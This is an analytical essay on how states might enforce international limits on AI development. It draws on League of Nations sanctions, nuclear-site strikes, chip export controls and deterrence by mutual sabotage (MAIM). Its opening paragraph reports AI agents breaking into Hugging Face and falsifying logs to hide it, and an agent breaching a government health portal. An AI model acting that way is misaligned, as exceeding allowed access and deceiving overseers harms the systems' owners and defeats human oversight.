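States enforcing limits on AI might sometimes have a victim to respond to. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, describes two cases from 2026 in which AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into computer systems. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models penetrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

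These victims are identifiable, and one of them is a state, but what harmed them was a break-in by a system that its developer had failed to contain. No government had broken a limit on AI, and the harm did not depend on how much compute had gone into training the models. Australia could reasonably ask for an apology, an explanation and better security, but it would have no obvious grounds to demand the shutdown of a data centre in another country.

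The US and Chinese presidents agreed in September to set up a communication channel for serious AI incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an AI agent would be a likely trigger. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during research and deliberate attacks using AI. A secret training run that went as its owners intended would fit neither category.

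Victims of one activity can still build support for limits on a related one. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Tens of millions of people in Japan signed petitions against testing, and protest spread abroad. The 1963 test ban covered the atmospheric tests that caused nearly all the fallout but left out underground ones, so governments acted mainly on the part that had injured people. If AI follows that pattern, states may agree to keep their agents out of one another's computers long before they agree on how large a model anyone may train.

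Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, argue that binding rules may become possible only after an AI crisis makes inaction too damaging. They cite the nuclear safety rules that followed the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and the banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. They add that crises do not reliably produce good rules, and recommend drafting treaties and training technical bodies before a crisis. Their examples are better evidence that states will write rules after a disaster than that they will enforce them against a great power. The Soviet Union had strong reason to cooperate after Chernobyl because the accident happened at its own reactor.

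### When every state is a potential victim

A secret AI project may endanger other states even if none of them asks for help. If it could produce a system that nobody controls, or one that lets its owner dominate everyone else, the states that would have to enforce the agreement are themselves at risk. In 1935 Ethiopia stood to lose its independence but could not stop Italy, and Britain, which might have been able to, had little at stake there. With AI, the state most able to enforce the agreement would also be one of the main potential victims.

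A simple calculation shows when this matters. A government acting out of self-interest joins in if

reduction in the chance of disaster due to its own action × loss in a disaster > cost of acting.

Suppose a disaster would cost every country twenty years of its national income. The table compares a small state considering cutting trade with the offender with a decisive state, such as the United States facing a Chinese project or China facing an American one.

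| | Small state | Decisive state |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of disaster | 0.001 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Expected benefit, in a year's income | 0.02% | 20% |
| Cost of acting, in a year's income | 1% | 3% |
| Worth acting alone? | No | Yes |

The small state would pay fifty times what its action is worth to it. But a hundred such states acting together would cut the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth 2% of a year's income to each of them, twice what each would pay. Each state would gain if they all acted, but it would gain more by leaving the work to the others, which economists call free-riding. The decisive state cannot free-ride, because no other state can replace it.

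States acted to protect the ozone layer without a victim asking for help. In the 1980s scientists found that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that phasing them out would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country did the same. The United States then pushed for the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which almost every state eventually joined.

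For AI, the decisive state's calculation is more fragile than the table suggests, because it assumes that the government fully accepts the estimate of the danger. If the government thinks there is only a 10% chance that the estimate is right, and otherwise sees no danger, the benefit of acting falls from 20% to 2% of a year's income and acting is no longer worthwhile. With these numbers, the government would need to think there is at least a 15% chance that the estimate is right.

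The cost could also be much higher. If confronting another nuclear power brought a 1% risk of a war as costly as the disaster, that risk alone would add 20% of a year's income to the cost and cancel the whole benefit. Britain reasoned similarly about Italy, though with a smaller war in mind. It expected to win a naval war in the Mediterranean but feared losing ships that it might need against Germany and Japan.

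Small states do not always free-ride either. Yugoslavia in 1935 and Estonia in 2022 both sacrificed a lot, but the aggressor was close by, so they had far more to lose than the average member. A dangerous AI system built covertly in a Chinese data centre might threaten Chile as much as Vietnam, so few small states might have a special reason to act. The opposing argument is therefore strongest for one or two powerful states, and only if they believe the danger is real.

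### What people and governments now believe

The Pew Research Center, Gallup, the Future of Life Institute and Edelman all polled people about AI in 2025. Pew and Gallup are established American pollsters, the Future of Life Institute campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, and Edelman is a public-relations firm that measures trust.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
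| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
| Pew, January–April 2025 | About 28,000 adults in 25 countries, not including China | The same | Median of 34% more concerned, 16% more excited, 42% equally both |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
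| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never; 5% favoured fast development with little regulation |
| Edelman, autumn 2025 | About 1,000 people in each country | Do you trust AI? | 87% in China and 32% in the United States said yes |

Americans appear to favour limits by a wide margin, though a campaigning group asked the question about superhuman AI, and few respondents are likely to have thought much about the subject. Gallup also found that 79% of Americans thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, which is hard to reconcile with a shared limit. The Chinese figures come from online panels that tend to overrepresent educated city dwellers, and people who trust AI may still want limits on it. Even so, a Chinese government that wanted to continue a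 banned project would probably face less public doubt than an American one.

None of these questions covered what sacrifices people would accept to enforce a limit. The Peace Ballot did, and 87% supported economic measures while 59% supported military ones. The polls also came before the agent intrusions of 2026, which may have made people more worried.

Governments have expressed less support for limits than the American public has. On 19 November 2026, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". He said the technology was "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

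Trump met Xi Jinping the same day. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that the two countries' competition over AI would not affect this agreement, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

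VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement on AI in military decisions. At the same summit, the United States, China and Russia put in writing that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to Sputnik. Even a written AI agreement would cover how armies use AI without limiting how capable the systems become. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel covered by VOA that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-Chinese relations allow. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

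Other governments are mostly trying to secure access to the technology. Wilkinson and her colleagues write that middle powers such as Britain are counting on AI for growth, and that many poorer countries depend on the United States or China for it, so they have little interest in strict rules. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports. Japan and South Korea make equipment and memory that advanced AI chips need, so their help would be useful in enforcing limits on AI. For now they are cooperating to keep the technology secure, which could make limits easier to enforce later but does not commit them to any.

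The American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress in November to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on the risk of losing control of such systems.

### Whether convinced leaders would enforce

MIRI's researchers know that governments are not convinced of the danger from superintelligence, but argue that they would act very differently if they were. A member of MIRI's technical governance team writes that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone "will be aggressive about enforcement". They would spend billions on better monitoring, demand intrusive inspections, and threaten to destroy another country's AI infrastructure even at the risk of military retaliation. The researcher calls this "verification at gunpoint" and says that leaders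 would need to share only a fraction of MIRI's concern. The researcher cites the American mobilisation in the Second World War as evidence that people can make enormous efforts against a threat to their existence.

The calculation above partly supports this. If the loss is far greater than twenty years' income, even a small state's contribution could be worth making, and a decisive state would accept a substantial risk of war. But the argument holds only if leaders in several countries become convinced at about the same time and stay convinced through changes of government, and American policy on Ukraine shifted within weeks of a new president taking office.

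Critics of Plan A raise objections that also apply to MIRI's claim. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that a leader would be trading a diffuse and uncertain danger from AI for a concrete one, because the other side would gain the power to wreck the country's economy. It also compares AI with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air. The equivalent warning for AI would be a panel of experts, who often disagree, saying that something dangerous might be happening. One of Plan A's authors replied that even a loosely organised deal would be better than the present situation, and that whichever country is falling behind would have more reason to want one.

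Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a shared danger does not settle who keeps the technological lead. The terms that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make a deal unacceptable in Washington. He also says Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI industry of their own to a stronger international one that exposed their research and limited the Communist Party's control. If he is right, better information about the danger would not be enough to make states enforce limits.

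Fear of the danger might not stop a government from cheating. It would want a lower limit for everyone, but it could gain by going slightly above whatever limit the others kept, especially if it trusted its own scientists to be careful. In the Second World War, for example, American leaders feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and they responded by building one first.

The scientists at Los Alamos considered whether an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and concluded that it would not, so they did not expect a bomb to destroy the country that made it. A leader who thought superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, would have good reason to stop others from building it and no reason to race for it. But a leader who mainly feared that a rival would get it first would have the same reason to race that Roosevelt had. Bessent's remark in November about keeping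 the American lead expresses that fear.

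## Choosing pressure that works against a great power, and in time

Governments that wanted to stop a great power from breaking an AI agreement would need pressure that hurt it and worked before it got what it wanted. The League's sanctions against Italy over its invasion of Abyssinia began on 18 November 1935, 46 days into the war and 169 days before it ended. In February 1936 a committee of League experts estimated that an oil embargo would take three to three and a half months to work, if the United States at least limited its sales to Italy to their usual level. On those figures, an embargo that started with the other sanctions could have worked by early March, two months before Addis Ababa fell. But the United States, which produced about 60% of the world's oil, was outside the League, and American companies were selling Italy more than usual.

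### The time available

Outsiders have less time to act as a covert AI project advances. The table assumes a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the Chinese project in Plan A.

| Stage | Time needed | What outsiders can still block |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the chips | Years | Deliveries of chips |
| Building the site | Usually a year or more | Power and cooling equipment, and the remaining chips |
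| One training run of 10^27 FLOP | 46 days | The run itself |
| Copying the finished weights | Hours or days | Very little |

Some of these stages can go faster. In 2024 xAI got the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus data centre running in 122 days by converting a disused factory. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill two terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send anywhere in about four and a half hours.

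A coalition that acted as quickly as the League of Nations would begin its sanctions on the day the training run ended. Economic pressure often takes much longer to organise, even among allies. The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022 and needed the Netherlands to do the same, but the Dutch controls took effect only on 1 September 2023. The 329-day delay was longer than the whole Abyssinian war, and Chinese chipmakers bought large amounts of equipment in the meantime.

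Suppose a trade embargo needs 100 days to do serious harm. To influence a 46-day training run, it has to begin at least 54 days before the run starts, while the site is still under construction. Other governments can act that early only if the unfinished site already counts as a breach, which is a good reason to have a rule about where chips may be kept.

The offender's incentives also change when the training run ends. Until then, it can stop and lose only the money and time it has spent. Afterwards, any threat has to make it give up a finished model that fits on a few disks.

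However, one run would seldom complete a project. Plan A expects the Chinese project to take more than a decade, so a government that discovered it in the third year might have years to respond. The government would not know how many, and it would have to assume that the project already had some useful models.

### A narrower supply than oil

Far fewer companies supply AI chips than supplied oil in the 1930s. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of them, according to MIRI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of these in only a couple of plants, and it makes around 90% of the most advanced processors overall. TSMC depends on machines that print tiny circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for the special memory that feeds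 data to the processors.

Four governments acting together could cut off the best chips to almost any country, because a country that loses access to TSMC and ASML cannot buy equivalent products elsewhere. An effective oil embargo on Italy would have needed the cooperation of Romania, the Soviet Union, Iran and the United States, among others, and any of them could have replaced much of what another withheld.

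But an oil embargo hurts more every week because an army must replace the oil it burns, whereas a data centre can keep working with the chips it has. If a tenth of the 500,000 chips failed in a year and nobody replaced them, the run of 10^27 FLOP would take 51 days instead of 46. A chip embargo mainly limits how large the offender's stock can grow, so it is most useful years before a crisis.

The United States also controls much of this supply and could itself be the offender. China, the other likely offender, is building its own supply chain. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to a US congressional committee in April, compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project. By his account, Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90% of that market.

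China is mainly short of factories that can make advanced chips. Without EUV machines, its chipmakers have to pass each wafer through older equipment several times, which spoils many chips and raises the cost of the rest. They are still trying to increase output from 20,000 advanced wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

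### What export controls on China achieved

The United States has used this form of pressure against a great power since October 2022, when it began trying to keep its best AI chips out of China. The first rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which stayed within the limits by passing data between chips more slowly, and Washington took a year to ban those too. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

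Smugglers supplied more. In 2025 CNAS estimated that they had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. If all 140,000 chips were H100s in one place, they could complete the 10^27 run in about five and a half months. But smuggled chips go to many different buyers, and a government would have to collect them secretly.

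American policy has also changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, and in July it allowed them again. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department began considering licences case by case in January 2026. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying, partly to help its own chipmakers. According to HotHardware, Nvidia's August 2026 forecast for the next quarter assumed no data-centre revenue from China, so the licences seem to have added little to China's supply by then.

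The controls probably slowed Chinese developers. Chan says that they have less computing power than their American rivals and that their best models trail by several months or more. They compensate by designing models that need less computation, and some train their models on the answers of better American ones, a technique called distillation. But the controls are only one cause of the gap, since Chinese companies also have much less money. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

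Analysts disagree more about the long run. Chan argues that the controls slow China's AI work now but may speed up its chip industry over the medium and long term, because they have pushed Chinese AI companies to work with Chinese chipmakers. MIRI says China has been slow to copy each link of the chain because modern chips are so complex. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, estimated in late 2025 that Huawei would produce only a few per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

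These claims are more compatible than they seem. Chinese companies can have 41% of a home market that Nvidia has largely lost and still make very little by world standards. McGuire's comparison matters more for a coalition trying to stop a project this year, but Chan's point is more serious for an agreement that may have to last for decades, such as MIRI's, because each use of the embargo gives China another reason to make sure the next one fails.

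### From suspended cooperation to sabotage

MIRI's measures begin with sanctions and go on to cyberattacks that interrupt the work, and then to the seizure or disabling of hardware.

Suspending cooperation is quicker and cheaper than any of these. The coalition could cut off a member's access to its shared computing clusters within a day. This would hurt a small country but have little effect on the United States or China, because they would own most of the clusters.

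Trade cuts hurt a great power more, but it can often endure them. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves within days of the invasion of Ukraine. Russia's economy shrank slightly that year and then grew again, and the war continued.

An embargo that hurts its target can also provoke it to attack. In the summer of 1941, after Japan occupied southern Indochina, the United States cut off the oil exports that had provided about 80% of Japan's supply. Japan's leaders knew that their reserves would run out within about two years, and a little over four months after the cutoff they attacked Pearl Harbor. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, uses this case in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, as an example of how strategic desperation leads states into disastrous wars. If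 China lost access to foreign chips, it might similarly attack Taiwan, where the factories that supply its rivals are within easy range of Chinese missiles.

China can also retaliate by cutting trade. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China announced broad new controls on rare earths. On 30 October, a month after the American extension, Trump and Xi met, and each side agreed to suspend its new measure for a year.

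Sabotage might work faster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes methods including cyberattacks, secretly corrupting a model during training, and destroying data centres. It cites as precedents Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These efforts had mixed results, since North Korea still has nuclear weapons and Iran soon replaced the centrifuges it lost.

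MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives reasons to expect that sabotage would only delay AI development. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference, and they save copies along the way, so they could return to the last good one. A cyberattack on the chips would have to reach different kinds of hardware run by different organisations, and the operators could cut the power before it spread. If each attack set the developers back three days, a saboteur would need about ten successful attacks to delay a run by a month, and the defenders would be looking for the intruder after the first.

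### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could hold back great powers without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed such a system with Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

The argument assumes that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others. No rival could trust it to refrain, so each would rather disable the project than let it finish. AI projects are easy to disable because they depend on huge, hot data centres that are hard to build underground, and most companies guard their information poorly. If every government understands this, none will make an open bid for dominance. The proposal also includes measures to keep this arrangement stable, such as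 agreed steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and inspections.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles a regime for limiting AI, but without a treaty. Any state that feels threatened can act for itself, without a judge or a vote, so MAIM avoids the League's problem of persuading distant members to act. But each state decides alone what counts as a breach and how to punish it.

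Critics doubt that states could see enough to make the threat work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI lacks, or may lack, most of the seven features they list as having made nuclear deterrence effective. A rival might hide a data centre, or work in the open while outsiders couldn't tell how dangerous its system was. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, warns that rivals may not recognise the critical threshold before someone crosses it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes poor visibility its central objection.

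Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race towards superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it does not show that a state could deter a rival by threatening to sabotage work it cannot see. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that fear of sabotage would push states to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state must know that a rival has crossed the line before it can carry out its threat, and it would learn this from the inspections that the threat is supposed to obtain.

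The line is also in dispute. Hendrycks suggests drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human help. MIRI objects that states could reach that point gradually, with no single step that clearly justified an attack, and that waiting for it would leave almost no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that vague lines can still deter, since no country has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

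MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. That seems better for enforcement, because outsiders would have the months or years of the first two stages in the table to act, instead of the weeks of the third. But it would also rule out much more work that is harmless.

Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives up its project because of MAIM loses about as much as it would in an attack. Suppose success is worth 100 units to a government and sabotage has an 80% chance of preventing it. Carrying on is then worth 20 units on average, minus whatever the government spends or loses by trying. Stopping is worth nothing, so the threat deters the government only if it would spend or lose more than 20 units by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would have to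 spend heavily on protecting its project, and that MAIM can be useful even if it only slows the project down.

An agreement could strengthen the threat of sabotage, because a state that kept to it would have something to lose. If permitted data centres and normal trade were worth 30 units to the government in this example, and it was certain to lose them by cheating, the 20 units would no longer be worth pursuing. The threat and the agreement would then both help deter cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja also see MAIM as a path towards enforceable agreements.

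The risk of escalation is the most serious objection. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and then their threat would fail. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM would work without escalation only if all the important people on both sides already believed in it, and that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". The phrase recalls a remark President Kennedy made during the Cuban missile crisis, when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace.

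James Fearon, a political scientist who writes in the same collection as Mueller, doubts the underlying assumption that AI could let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Thousands of untested steps would have to work at once, while the rival could add decoys, hide weapons or spread them out. If he is right, falling behind in AI would be bad for a nuclear power but would not threaten its survival, so that power would have less reason to attack. Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe, so a false fear of being disarmed could still lead to a strike.

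Other RAND researchers would rather make states less afraid of losing the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend greater resilience to deter conflict over AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Greater resilience works against both MAIM and Plan A, which rely on each side's data centres staying vulnerable. A rival has less reason to attack a data centre that can survive, but also has no way to stop a forbidden run there.

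### What strikes on nuclear sites show

Governments have bombed other countries' nuclear sites to stop weapons programmes, which is the closest precedent for an attack on a data centre.

| Strike | State of the project | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, June 1981 | One reactor, not yet running | Iraq began secret uranium enrichment the next year |
| Israel on Syria, September 2007 | One reactor, nearly finished | Syria cleared the site and built no known replacement |
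| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Working enrichment plants and a stock of enriched uranium | Heavy damage, but inspectors lost track of the uranium |

The Syrian strike came closest to ending a programme. Israel found the reactor months before it could have started and destroyed it in one night, and both governments kept quiet enough for Syria to avoid retaliating. The Iraqi strike also destroyed its target, but it pushed the work into secret. Before the strikes on Iran, the country already had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, which could be moved. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors who could have said where the uranium was. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

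Attackers would face the same choice of when to act against a training run. A strike on a half-built data centre would be like the one on Syria. After the run, they would have to find copies of a file, which are much easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium.

Strikes could delay an AI project for longer than they delayed Iraq, because a country that lost 500,000 chips could not make new ones in a workshop. A strike would destroy chips the country already had, which an embargo would leave untouched, and an embargo would stop it from replacing them unless it had its own chip factories.

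But none of the three targets had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964, and North Korea's main reactor site in 1994, but did neither. It has never attacked either country's nuclear sites since that country first tested a bomb. Fearon argues that when something a nuclear state values enough is threatened, it can respond by raising the risk of nuclear war, so even a great advantage in AI would give others little power to coerce it.

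Limited attacks between nuclear states can end without catastrophe. In May 2025 India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases and stopped after four days. But each government could see that the other was not trying to destroy it. Chinese or American leaders might not be sure of that if missiles hit an AI project they thought their country's future depended on.

### If China were the offender

Suppose American intelligence finds an unregistered site in western China with 200,000 of a planned 500,000 H100-equivalents installed. The United States and its partners control most of the means of economic pressure, as the table shows.

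| Lever | If China offends | If the United States offends |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | The offender |
| Advanced chip factories | Taiwan, though China has its own | Taiwan, though TSMC and Intel have American plants |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | Netherlands, which needs American parts |
| Memory | South Korea and the United States | South Korea |
| Rare earths | The offender | China |
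| Access to the dollar system | United States | The offender |
| Pressure from inside | Party leaders | Congress, courts, companies and the press |

The partners could stop deliveries of foreign chips at once. China would then have to find the other 300,000 H100-equivalents at home. Chan reports that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026 and that another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned 500,000. If each were worth half an H100, the site would need 600,000, nearly half of that year's output. China could divert that many, but both proposals for an AI regime would require foreign inspectors in its factories, who would probably notice the missing chips.

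The embargo and inspections together might therefore keep the site at 200,000 chips, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 116 days instead of 46. That is well short of the League's 169 days, and China could use the time to threaten rare-earth exports or pressure Taiwan. If Beijing did not give way, Washington would have to choose between sabotage, which might add a few weeks, and a missile strike on a nuclear power. Washington's best chance would be to find the site earlier, when it held fewer chips.

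### If the United States were the offender

An American breach would be harder to stop. American companies already own most of the world's AI computing power, so an embargo on new chips would come too late. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could refuse to supply more, but all three depend on American military protection, and the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines contain light sources made in California. The United States could keep existing chips running for years while it pressed those countries to resume deliveries.

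China can apply economic pressure of its own by restricting rare earth exports, which led the United States to suspend controls within a month in 2025. That dispute was over trade, however, and an American president who believed that superintelligence was months away might accept a magnet shortage until then.

China might therefore threaten sabotage, and the balance there is less one-sided. Mueller and his RAND colleagues note that a state losing the race might gladly accept losses if its opponent lost more. If each country wrecked the other's AI industry, the United States would lose more. But Mueller also suggests that Chinese leaders might have no interest in attacking. They could let the Americans do the expensive work and copy the results, and Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very probably steal an American model. One defender of MAIM, replying to them, counts such theft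 as a kind of attack because it narrows the gap between rivals. But if an agreement was meant to prevent the model from existing, theft would make its failure worse, because two great powers would then have the model.

The strongest pressure might come from inside the United States. Congress could cut off money, courts could enforce a treaty that Congress had written into law, and engineers could talk to reporters or refuse to work. But presidents have evaded such limits. In October 1984 Congress barred American intelligence agencies from supporting the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. National Security Council staff kept supplying them in secret, partly with money from arms sales to Iran, until a crashed supply plane and a Lebanese magazine exposed the operation in the autumn of 1986. A secret AI project could complete many training runs in two years.

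The United States, which has most of the means of applying pressure, is therefore the country that others would find hardest to punish. Chinese leaders would see this before they signed anything. Plan A's kill switches and its data centres in third countries would give China leverage over American computing that it does not have now, and China would have it before any breach, while there was still time to use it. The United States would have to agree to this while it was ahead in AI.

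## Reversing the gain after a breach

Ethiopia and China both recovered their land, but only because Italy and Japan later fought and lost a much larger war. Italy declared war on Britain and France in June 1940. British-led forces attacked Italian East Africa in January 1941, and on 5 May Haile Selassie entered Addis Ababa, exactly five years after the Italian army had. China did not recover its land until August 1945, when the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria and Japan surrendered.

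Even after the aggressors were driven out, recovery was slow and incomplete. Under an agreement of January 1942, Britain controlled Ethiopia's currency and foreign trade, and it held the last of the eastern border districts until 1955. The Soviet troops who drove the Japanese out of Manchuria shipped much of its industrial machinery home before they left in 1946. In 1947 Italy agreed to pay Ethiopia $25 million, but Ethiopia put the damage at about £185 million, or some $745 million at the time. Ethiopia also counted 760,000 dead, a figure historians dispute.

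Land is fairly easy to give back because everyone knows where it is and a conqueror cannot keep a copy of it, as a developer could with an AI model.

### What refusing recognition achieved

The Lytton Commission had advised against recognising Manchukuo, and in February 1933 the League's members pledged not to. Japan had already recognised it in September 1932, and El Salvador followed in 1934. Counting Japan, five governments had recognised it by the end of 1937 and 22 by 1943. Of the 21 besides Japan, 17 were allies of Germany or Japan, members of their pact against communism, or governments under their control.

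Governments that withheld recognition from Manchukuo still did business there. British consuls stayed in Harbin and Mukden and dealt with the new authorities. Germany signed a trade agreement in 1936, two years before it recognised the state, and China itself opened postal, rail and trade links. Withholding recognition sometimes brought retaliation. The authorities in Harbin confiscated Polish businesses and gave Poland's refusal as the reason.

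Recognition mattered more in court, where it decided Haile Selassie's claim for £10,613 that the British company Cable and Wireless owed to Ethiopia's government. The law report *Haile Selassie v. Cable and Wireless, Limited (No. 2)* (1938) records rulings on 27 July and 6 December. Haile Selassie won in July, when Britain accepted that Italy controlled Ethiopia but still regarded him as its lawful ruler. In November Britain recognised the king of Italy as emperor instead, and in December the Court of Appeal reversed the judgment for that reason, as the newspaper report *Selassie Loses Case* explains.

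Some people went on relying on the League's position. In 1939 the MP Eleanor Rathbone asked in Parliament about officials in Palestine who had urged the emperor's representative to surrender the Ethiopian consulate to Italy. She pointed out that Britain governed Palestine on behalf of the League, which had not recognised the conquest (Hansard, 1939). A year later Italy was at war with Britain, and *Help for Abyssinia*, a press report of August 1940, describes the British government's statement that it no longer considered itself bound by its recognition of the conquest.

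Refusing recognition therefore did nothing to remove either army, but it made restoration simpler once the armies had gone, because few governments had to withdraw recognition of the conquest. The policy can work over long periods. The United States never recognised the 1940 Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and all three recovered their independence in 1991.

### Chips, weights and methods

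A successful covert AI project would give its owner several kinds of gain, and other states could take back only some of them.

| Gain | Can others take it away? | Can they confirm that it is gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Yes, by removing or monitoring them | Yes, by counting them |
| Model weights | Only by finding every copy | No reliable method exists |
| Methods the researchers learned | No | No |
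| A lead over rivals | It shrinks if the rivals keep improving | Only by testing the offender's best model |

Model weights are the hardest gain to recover. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that copying them is trivial for anyone with unrestricted access, even if the file is terabytes in size. The offender might not have the only copies, because foreign spies could have stolen the file. If the offender had put the model online, outsiders could also have partly reconstructed it by training a smaller model on its answers.

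Suppose an offender has ten copies of a model on disks in different places, and inspectors have a 90% chance of finding each one. Their chance of finding all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Even with a 99% chance of finding each copy, they would miss at least one about a tenth of the time, and they would not know how many copies there had been.

South Africa dismantled six nuclear bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The IAEA could compare the country's stock of highly enriched uranium with the production records of the plant that made it. Inspectors could not check for copies of an AI model this way, because making a copy uses up nothing they could measure.

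Companies already face a small version of this problem, because European law lets people demand that a company erase their data and requires the company to show that it has complied. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) examines databases that mark a record as deleted but leave it in storage. A search returns nothing, yet someone with access to the storage can reconstruct the record. The paper proposes encrypting the data, destroying the key and issuing a signed proof of the destruction. That could help with model weights that had never left monitored equipment unencrypted, but a secret project's weights probably wouldn't meet that condition.

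*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) is about how to show that a language model has forgotten particular training data. It reports that developers can forge their training records and that outsiders' tests give weak evidence. An inspector trying to confirm that a model no longer exists lacks even that, because the inspector has no model to test.

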